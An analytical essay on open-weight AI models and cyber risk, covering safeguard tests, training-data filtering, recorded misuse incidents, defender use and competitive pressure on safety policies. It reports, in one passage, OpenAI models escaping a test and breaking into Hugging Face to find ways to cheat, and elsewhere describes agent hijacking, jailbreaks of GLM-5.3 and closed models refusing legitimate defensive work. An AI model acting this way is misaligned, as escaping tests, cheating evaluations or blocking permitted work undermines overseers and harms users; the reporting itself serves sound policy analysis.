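GLM-5.2 did better at resisting attacks on its own users. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a calendar entry, hoping the agent will obey them. None of 31 published attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, the model resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models. This kind of protection will probably survive release better than refusals, because the person running the model wants to keep it.

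SaferAI, another safety non-profit, judged the same model more harshly. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. The cyber result for GLM-5.2 matches CAISI's on exploit building, but the biology results differ, perhaps because questions with an obvious peaceful use trigger fewer refusals. Opus 4.7's refusals could also hinder a company testing its own defences.

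UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so the institutes probably tested a hosted version. If the host was running filters, they did not stop these attempts either.

The American models that outperformed K3 in those tests had their service-level safeguards switched off, because the institutes wanted to measure the most each model could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, so the capability scores overstate the advantage an attacker with an ordinary account would gain by choosing an American model over K3.

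AISI also encountered few refusals when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without using the developers' own services. V4-Pro sometimes refused short cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but complied after a few retries.

Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The following month, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

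Anthropic sells a rival product and chose the techniques, so the contrast with Claude needs confirmation from someone else. The figures for GLM-5.3 are easier to believe because they agree with what official testers found in GLM-5.2 and K3.

All these tests used only prompts. Anyone who has the weights can remove the trained refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

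### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filtering training data could increase tamper resistance, which is how hard it is to undo a model's safeguards by changing its weights. A model trained to refuse questions about making a pathogen more infectious may still contain the information, in which case an attacker only has to retrain it to stop refusing. If the developer removed the relevant texts before training, the attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

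O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and read 550 billion tokens. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks.
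2. A small language model read the remaining documents and judged whether they really concerned dangerous topics.

The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. For the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search had flagged. This discarded many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones, in total 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a later part that used more specialised text.

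The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The unfiltered model scored about 50%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

To measure tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on the kind of text removed from their training data. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, and 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Earlier methods had struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps.

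The attack used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, so an attacker with more text might have succeeded. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, and they think the realistic aim is to make that retraining laborious.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, gave some protection. But none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents containing the dangerous information.

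It is uncertain how well filtering works on frontier models, which are hundreds of times larger. Large models often learn more from each example, so a few missed documents might teach them what the filter was meant to exclude. Casper and colleagues cite one study in which filtering had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They add that developers rarely publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to say why some attempts work and others fail. They conclude from the studies so far that removing a whole field of science gives lasting protection, but removing a narrow topic or a general tendency such as abusive language does not.

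### Why cyber skill is harder to leave out

Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed security material from two parts of the model's training but kept the general programming work. The two parts were mid-training, a late stage that uses selected text, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

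On Moonshot's internal exploit test, the model trained with these precautions succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without them, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If the test had only 21 tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, even a small reduction can matter. K3.1 Pro scored one task above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an existing open-weight model, before the removal and one task below it afterward, though the test had only 21 tasks.

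The effect may have been small partly because much of an attacker's skill is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot could not have removed without ruining the product. Casper and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. They also ask whether a model can assemble a dangerous ability from individually harmless material, which would be another possible reason.

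A coding agent also depends less on memory than a model answering biology questions. It can open the program it is attacking, run it and study the errors. ExploitBench also supplies the fix for each flaw, which shows where the flaw is. Filtering gave O'Brien and colleagues' models the least protection in much the same situation, when the models were given the missing information.

The timing of the removal may matter too. O'Brien and colleagues began filtering text at the start of training, while The News International describes changes only to later stages. K3.1 Pro may already have been trained on much text about computer security before those stages.

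Still, specialised practice seems to improve a model's cyber skill. Kimi K3 programmed almost as well as the leading closed models in Moonshot's own tests, yet it never took full control of the target on ExploitBench. Leaving security exercises out of training may slow the growth of this skill, even if it cannot prevent it.

Moonshot's two scores measure the models as the company trained them, so they do not show how K3.1 Pro would perform after someone retrained it on the missing material. A model that already solves 81% of the tasks would probably need much less retraining than O'Brien and colleagues' models, which had barely learned the subject.

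Filtering also weakens the model for defenders. According to The Indian Express, Moonshot argued that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Anthropic can offer Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2, with different safeguards, to vetted defenders. By contrast, a developer that publishes weights must give everyone who downloads them the same level of cyber skill, although it could sell a more capable version to vetted customers as a hosted service.

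### What to test before release

A test of a closed model can reasonably assume that its safeguards will stay on. For an open-weight model, developers also need to know what the model can do once someone has altered it. Casper and colleagues therefore call for tests in which evaluators deliberately tamper with a model. The results above suggest what such testing should include:

- **Practical tasks as well as questions.** GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the exploit-building tasks.
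- **Versions without refusals and versions retrained for harm.** Developers should report how much retraining a model withstood, since surviving a few dozen steps is much weaker evidence than surviving 10,000.
- **Tools and documents.** A filtered model may seem ignorant until it can search for what it lacks.
- **Models that people can already download.** The comparison shows how much risk the release would add.
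- **Attacks on the model's users.** Most people who download a model have no wish to misuse it, but hijacking and hidden faults could harm them.

Z.ai reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2 and, according to The Next Web, no safety framework. CAISI's evaluation did not test a version of the model with its refusals removed, so its capability scores may be too low if refusals limited the model's performance on some tasks. The scores also don't show what the model could do after retraining on specialist material.

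Tests also need to come early enough to affect the decision to release the weights. CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, and Moonshot released them on schedule.

Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages. A developer would first offer the model as a hosted service, watch for unexpected uses and adjust its plans before publishing the weights. Moonshot delayed the weights of K3.1 Pro by less than two weeks and Z.ai delayed those of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which left both companies some time to do this.

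A developer may discover within two weeks that a model is dangerous, but that is too little time to filter the data and retrain the model. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may learn that filtering has failed only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start over. A developer that discovers the problem during a short delay can either withhold the weights or strengthen the model's refusals, which users can remove.

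## What misuse and what defensive use have been recorded

Weak safeguards do harm only if people exploit them. The evidence that they do consists of tests of what a model could do for an attacker, tools adapted for crime and put up for sale, and confirmed incidents. Most of the numbers come from tests. In one set, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Because these attacks were simulated, incidents are needed to show what attackers have done.

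### Tools sold to criminals

Google Threat Intelligence Group follows advertisements for AI tools on English- and Russian-language criminal forums. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a market that matured during 2025, with several tools that each cover multiple stages of an attack. Sellers of almost every notable tool promised help with phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware. They price the tools like ordinary software, with advertisements in the free version and subscriptions for extra features.

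Buyers cannot easily tell which model they are paying for. The makers of one service, Xanthorox, claimed to have an independent model, but Google found in February 2026 that the service relied on jailbroken commercial products. The provider of a closed model can cut off a reseller it detects. Other sellers may use open-weight models, and Casper and colleagues cite research from 2025 that found versions fine-tuned for malicious tasks. The existence of these versions doesn't show how many people use them or whether they work better than the originals.

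The clearest harm from adapted open-weight models is outside programming. Casper and colleagues report that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Misuse of coding models may not develop the same way, because the strongest ones need a cluster of expensive chips, while many image generators run on a home computer.

### Malware that called a Qwen model

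On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned that someone posing as a ministry official was emailing malware to government bodies. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) calls the malware LAMEHUG and links it with moderate confidence to APT28. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), from SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that oversees CERT-UA, describes APT28 as controlled by Russian special services.

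The LAMEHUG malware sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. It collected details of the infected computer and copied the owner's documents for the attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

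The model contributed little, because its instructions were fixed in advance and a programmer could have put equivalent commands directly into the malware. Asking a model for the commands may have made the malware harder to recognise, since their wording can vary. But it also made the attack depend on Hugging Face's hosted service, which ran the model. Google thinks the attackers used stolen credentials to reach that service. Hugging Face could have cancelled those credentials, but nobody could have cut off access to a private copy that way.

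The malware could have used a closed model instead. Google found another piece of malware, PROMPTFLUX, that prompted Gemini to rewrite its code to evade antivirus software. It was still experimental and could not yet break into a victim's network. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

### Chinese groups and DeepSeek

The most substantial reports of open-weight misuse come from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company. In August 2026 it said that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled the number of attacks they carried out since they began handing routine work to AI. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes three groups:

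- Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws.
- Huapi attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek.
- Teleboyi used DeepSeek to gather 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's web domains.

Conventional software can do Teleboyi's work, and experienced hackers wrote exploits long before language models existed. DeepSeek seems to have saved these groups time, which would let the same number of people attack more targets. TeamT5's figure does not measure how much of the increase AI caused, because it compares the groups only with their own past. The groups may also have hired more people or received new orders. Successful attacks may not have doubled along with total attacks.

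TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said that Western models are highly sought after but take much more effort to misuse, and that DeepSeek is "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". DeepSeek's low running cost also attracts hackers. TeamT5 had found no incident involving the more capable Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers.

If TeamT5 is right about K3, cost limits misuse even after a developer has released the weights. But Moonshot had published K3's weights only about four weeks earlier, so investigators had little time to find a case of misuse. Cost is also a doubtful explanation for groups that rent the model, because the hypothetical session in the first section would cost about $4.26 with K3 at Moonshot's prices, which a state-backed group could easily afford. The hardware needed to run a private copy is a more likely obstacle.

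It is also unclear whether the three groups ran DeepSeek's models themselves. If they used DeepSeek's own service, the company could have seen their requests and closed their accounts.

### Abuse of closed models

Some of the most serious recorded attacks used closed models. According to NDTV, Anthropic said that Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude Code, its coding agent, in September 2025 to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic called it the first documented large cyberattack to run without substantial human involvement. Claude Code contributed much more to that attack than Qwen did to LAMEHUG. Another group, Slime22, posed as an engineer doing authorised tests and used Claude Code to move through the network of a Taiwanese technology company it had already entered.

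Attackers go to considerable trouble to get access to closed models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes software that registers premium accounts automatically and relays that pool accounts with several providers. Both help attackers evade spending limits and hide who is using the models. Their popularity suggests that some attackers still find closed models better, or at least more convenient, than the open ones they could download.

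Providers of closed models can sometimes use information from abusive requests to help defenders. In 2025, the Iranian state group MuddyWater asked Gemini for help with a script and, in doing so, revealed the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's campaign. A copy of Qwen running on the group's own computers might have given the same help, but no provider would have seen the information.

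Most abuse that providers describe makes familiar attacks quicker or cheaper. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 as cheaper attacks rather than new ones. The cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a distillation case, involved a model of the stronger Fable or Mythos class. The safeguards on those newer models may have worked, attackers may have found the older models sufficient, or Anthropic may have missed some abuse.

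### Why the cases cannot simply be added up

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations. About two thirds had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). No comparable count exists for open-weight models, because nobody can review the requests made to private copies.

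The incidents above came to light in quite different ways:

| Incident | Model | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Malware sent to Ukrainian officials | Qwen, open-weight | CERT-UA examined the malware, which named the model |
| Attacks by three Chinese groups | DeepSeek, open-weight (probable in one case) | TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs |
| Attacks on 30 organisations | Claude, closed | Anthropic disclosed them |
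| MuddyWater's malware development | Gemini, closed | Google saw the requests |

LAMEHUG was unusually easy to trace to Qwen because it had to contact the model by name while it ran. If the attackers had instead used Qwen beforehand to write ordinary malware, the finished program might have contained no sign of the model.

The number of recorded cases depends on how many incidents occur, what share of them are detected and what share of those are published. Suppose attackers carried out 100 attacks with closed models and 1,000 with private copies of open ones. If providers reported half of the closed-model attacks and investigators traced 2% of the others to an open model, the public record would contain 50 closed-model cases and 20 open-model cases. Closed models would appear to be the bigger problem even though attackers had used open models ten times as often.

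Closed providers' figures are incomplete too. NDTV reports that a company with about ten employees, which sells hacking software to at least four groups, used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Researchers at the security firm CyCraft learned of this from thousands of the hacking company's screenshots, which were on a publicly accessible drive. Banned accounts also do not correspond one-to-one with attackers, because one group can open many accounts and several groups can share a relay. The case studies that providers publish are not a random sample either. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones.

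Public registers of AI incidents have the same problems. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) attributes the doubling of attacks to DeepSeek, although TeamT5 could not always identify the model. The entry, which has an AI-generated summary, also puts several groups' attacks and the abuse of ChatGPT and Claude Code under one heading, so anyone counting entries would count them all as one incident.

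Investigators often cannot identify the model. In May 2026 Google announced the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's makers. The attack would have let someone with a stolen password get past a second login check, and the criminals planned to use it on a large scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group believed a model had helped because the code had a tidy, textbook-like layout and an invented severity score. Google did not think the model was Gemini, but the code's style was not enough to tell whether the model was open or closed.

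Early guesses about what kind of model is behind an attack can be far off, as a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. An autonomous agent took thousands of separate actions and stole credentials. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it did not know whether the agent ran on a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI announced that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a test and broken in. They were looking for information that would help them cheat in the test, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. The incident therefore doesn't count as criminal misuse of either hosted or open-weight models.

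### Defenders who need an unrestricted model

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, including Claude Fable 5. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems.

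Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion with other AI-assisted software when GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, helped staff work out what the intruder had touched. The company closed the flaws, replaced the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Headlines crediting GLM-5.2 with stopping the attack exaggerate its part. Hugging Face makes its money from sharing and hosting open models, but it said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It also advised other defenders to prepare a model they can run themselves before they need it.

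Developers of closed models can help defenders by vetting them for access. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the attack, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. But the intruder had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, so vetting helps only organisations that complete it before an attack. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that developers should control who gets which capabilities instead of refusing everyone or removing the safeguards. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models.

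### Semgrep's test of finding flaws

Many defenders want a model that can find flaws in their own code. Semgrep, a company that sells software for this, tested models on web applications that would show a user's records to someone else. Ordinary scanners struggle with this kind of flaw because the code contains nothing obviously dangerous and merely lacks a check. Semgrep scored each model with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

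where precision is the share of reported flaws that are real and recall is the share of real flaws that the model finds.

In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, while Claude Code scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer Opus models. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) warns that this was one task, one dataset and one run. The models also ran inside different programs, and the choice of program mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5.5 scored 20% in one program and 61% in Semgrep's own product, which directs the model to the relevant parts of the code.

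In August Semgrep tested more models, with these results:

| Model | Type | F1 | Recall | Cost per real flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 65.6% | 58.8% | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 48.0% | 34.5% | $0.08 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 36.9% | 24.4% | $0.33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 26.8% | 16.0% | $0.23 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 23.8% | 13.9% | $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 23.6% | 14.3% | $1.04 |
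| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open-weight | 12.5% | 6.7% | $0.02 |

GLM-5.2's score had fallen by 12 points, more than its June lead over the newer Opus models. The numbers of flaws are also small. The percentages for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are consistent with finding 19 and 17 of 119 flaws, respectively. The June result therefore does not establish that GLM-5.2 is better than Claude at this work.

GPT-5.6 Luna found about twice as many flaws as GLM-5.2, at roughly a third of the cost per flaw. A company that only wants to check its code cheaply may do better with a closed model. Open weights are more useful to a company that must keep the code on its own machines or analyse real attack material.

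In *The Kimi K3 Moment*, the software developer Bochinski (2026) claims that GLM-5.2 beat Claude because Claude refused the work. Semgrep does not say this in either account, and Claude Opus 5's top score in August suggests that Claude models will usually look for flaws of this kind. The security consultancy SRLabs also found that Claude Fable 5 planned code reviews and combined their findings without refusing. A model on SRLabs' own machines read the code, so Fable never saw it. Prompts from two different planning models together uncovered more flaws than prompts from either alone.

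Other tests support using open models to assist with security work. Hacktron's small test on recently fixed flaws put them only slightly behind the best closed models. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) mentions competitive results from another company, Graphistry, in security investigations. But Semgrep and Hacktron measured only how well models find flaws, and defenders also have to repair them. Google's agent for repairing flaws, CodeMender, runs on the closed Gemini models.

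### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Cheap models that miss most flaws are more useful to attackers than to defenders. DeepSeek V4 Flash finds 7% of flaws, at two cents each. An attacker may need only one of these, but a defender who fixes them all still has the other 93%. Defenders can reduce this disadvantage by running several models and by checking code before release, while attackers can't reach it. They also have better access to their own code than attackers do, unless it is open source.

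Attackers and defenders can both find flaws cheaply, so the time it takes to repair them matters more. By late May, open-source maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Cheaper models probably help attackers more where repairs are this slow, and defenders more where a company can fix its software within days. This is an inference, since nobody has measured the overall effect.

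Better data could test it. Security companies that investigate break-ins could record which model the attacker used, who hosted it and what it contributed in every case, not just the striking ones. TeamT5 could compare groups that adopted AI with similar groups that did not. Researchers could measure how soon attackers exploit newly announced flaws, and how soon most users install the fixes, before and after a major open-weight release. If fixes sped up more than attacks did, that would be evidence that defenders had gained more. Closed providers could report how many requests from verified defenders their safeguards block, which would show whether Hugging Face's experience is common.

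## Whether cheaper rivals make frontier developers and governments less cautious

When the safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 instead. A developer that loses customers this way has a reason to loosen its safeguards. Safety work can also delay a release and use computing power, so a rival that skips it can sell sooner and at a lower price.

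OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) likens this to giving up a fifth of a computing cluster, which overstates the share. If running the models takes 100 chips, monitoring takes another 20, or a sixth of the total of 120, and much of OpenAI's other work needs no such monitoring. The company said it would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, so its profits will probably fall.

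### The racing model

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how competition could erode safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project then ends in disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

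Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

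s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can afford more safety as its lead grows, and full safety once the lead reaches e. For example, suppose that taking every precaution would put a team four months behind where it would be if it took none:

| Lead over the second team | Leader's safety if e = 1 | Leader's safety if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25% | 50% |
| 2 months | 50% | 100% |
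| 4 months | 100% | 100% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. When μ and e are both 1, the probability of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities instead make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because a firm that holds back over a long period needs to know whether its rival is doing the same, whereas the teams in the older model choose only once. Open weights make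 a rival's capability unusually easy to check, which reduces safety in the older model but improves it in the newer one.

### How well an open-weight follower fits

Moonshot and DeepSeek can make money without finishing first, by selling a good enough model at a lower price or to customers whom a closed model refuses. *To regulate or not* (2019) fits this kind of competition somewhat better, because its safe developers have higher costs than unsafe ones and also move more slowly. In that model, unsafe developers risk a setback that only they suffer, and the risk grows the more often they skip precautions. Much of the harm from a misused open-weight model would fall on other people, so its developer has less reason to be careful than the model assumes.

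A lead of a few months can still leave room for caution. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights. A two-week pause, like the one OpenAI made in part of its training in the summer of 2026, would use up about a fifth of a lead that long. But nobody knows how long full precautions would delay a developer, and a closed developer's lead over its nearest closed rival may be much shorter.

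*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's choices in previous rounds. This suggests that followers are more tempted than leaders to cut corners on safety, and that leaders may then copy them. But the participants were playing a game and didn't have to consider staff, regulators or their reputation, as a real company does.

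Real followers have been cautious in some cases and not in others. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without reporting any safeguard results, but held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot removed security material from K3.1 Pro's training even though this made the model less useful to defenders.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Frontier developers' safety policies give more direct evidence, because some explicitly take competition into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

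If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of capability. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and it must meet three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards stay "more protective than the other AI developer", and it shares information to support this.

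Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would constrain OpenAI somewhat if the rival were a closed model with moderately good safeguards, but much less if the rival were open-weight, since almost any safeguard on a closed model is more protective than refusals that users can remove. The first condition is also easier to meet, because a closed model adds less risk when criminals can already download something similar.

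OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause in response to an open-weight release. GLM-5.3 comes close to the High level for cyber work, which includes automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. But OpenAI would have to confirm this and announce any change. It described stricter safeguards in its August and September 2026 announcements about its Astra models.

A rival's release could also influence OpenAI less visibly. When the company's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about those deployments' safeguards. Because this is part of the ordinary review, the group could accept weaker safeguards without OpenAI announcing that it had invoked the clause on rivals. No published evidence shows that this has happened.

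### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic has changed its policy more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, in 2023 it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and separated what it would do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

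In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

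| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors at the same level have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

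The first promise resembles the racing model's result that a longer lead allows more safety. A close competitor with weak safeguards, which could be an open-weight developer, would release Anthropic from the first two promises. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the promises do not cover, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026). But being free to pause is a much weaker commitment than the one it made in 2023.

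The first two promises apply only to models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. An open-weight model that is only good at hacking would not affect those promises. The policy gives no figure for a "significant lead", so it is unclear whether two or three months would count.

Anthropic has also made it harder to use a competitor's behaviour as an excuse. If the argument that other models already pose similar risks plays a major role in its decision to go ahead, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to encourage regulation.

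Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is good evidence that competition can weaken a written commitment, but weak evidence about open-weight models in particular, because Anthropic's explanation applies to every developer that might continue development. The rewrite also came two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and five months before Kimi K3.

### American restrictions and Kimi K3

Anthropic chose to limit access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the US government ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The suspension of Fable 5 was short, since Hugging Face was able to send requests to the model in July. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 later that month.

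Opponents of restrictions drew a new argument from K3. If attackers can download a capable Chinese model, they reasoned, limits on American models inconvenience only American companies and their customers. Mowshowitz, who rejects this view, wrote that some people wanted American developers to remove their filters because the "genie is out of the bottle". Others used the news to argue against AI regulation in general, warning that it would make the United States lose to China. In the racing model, fear of losing to a particular rival corresponds to a higher value of e, so the leader needs a longer lead before it will take full safety precautions.

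The argument depends on how close K3 was to the frontier. Axios ran a headline saying China had erased America's lead, a claim Mowshowitz traced to a single ranking by the testing site Arena. Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, and noted that a month now brings more progress than it used to. The official tests are evidence of a substantial gap, since the best American models could take full control of a target in the exploit-building test and K3 could not. Removing the safeguards from those American models would have given attackers an ability that downloadable models lacked.

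The case for relaxing safeguards is stronger when an open-weight model can already do the task. A filter that stops a security team from analysing old malware protects few people if criminals can get the same analysis from GLM-5.2. A closed provider could reasonably stop blocking such requests and still monitor the accounts that make them. If providers did this often enough, though, the safeguards on closed models would depend on what the least careful capable developer had released.

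China's draft export ban and DeepSeek's new policy on withholding risky weights also weaken the claim that restrictions limit only American companies. Both are recent, and their effect is uncertain.

Mowshowitz believes that exaggerated claims about Chinese models have repeatedly influenced policy in Washington. But the American response has gone beyond relaxing controls. The two House chairmen, for example, want the government to help build American open-weight models and to ban Chinese ones from federal systems. How careful such a programme would be depends on what testing the government requires before release.

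### OpenAI's delays in August and September

OpenAI slowed the release of its forthcoming Astra model in the weeks after K3's release, when a quick loss of caution caused by cheaper rivals would probably have shown. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

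On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research systems and monitoring. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and many Astra workloads remained paused. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Three days later, it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was competing on price while spending more on safety.

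The July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own models carried out, explains much of this caution. A company that has just caused a public incident has commercial and legal reasons to tighten its controls, whatever its competitors are doing. The delay to Astra was also fairly short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that the model was the first to reach the Critical level, and the company had released it by late that month.

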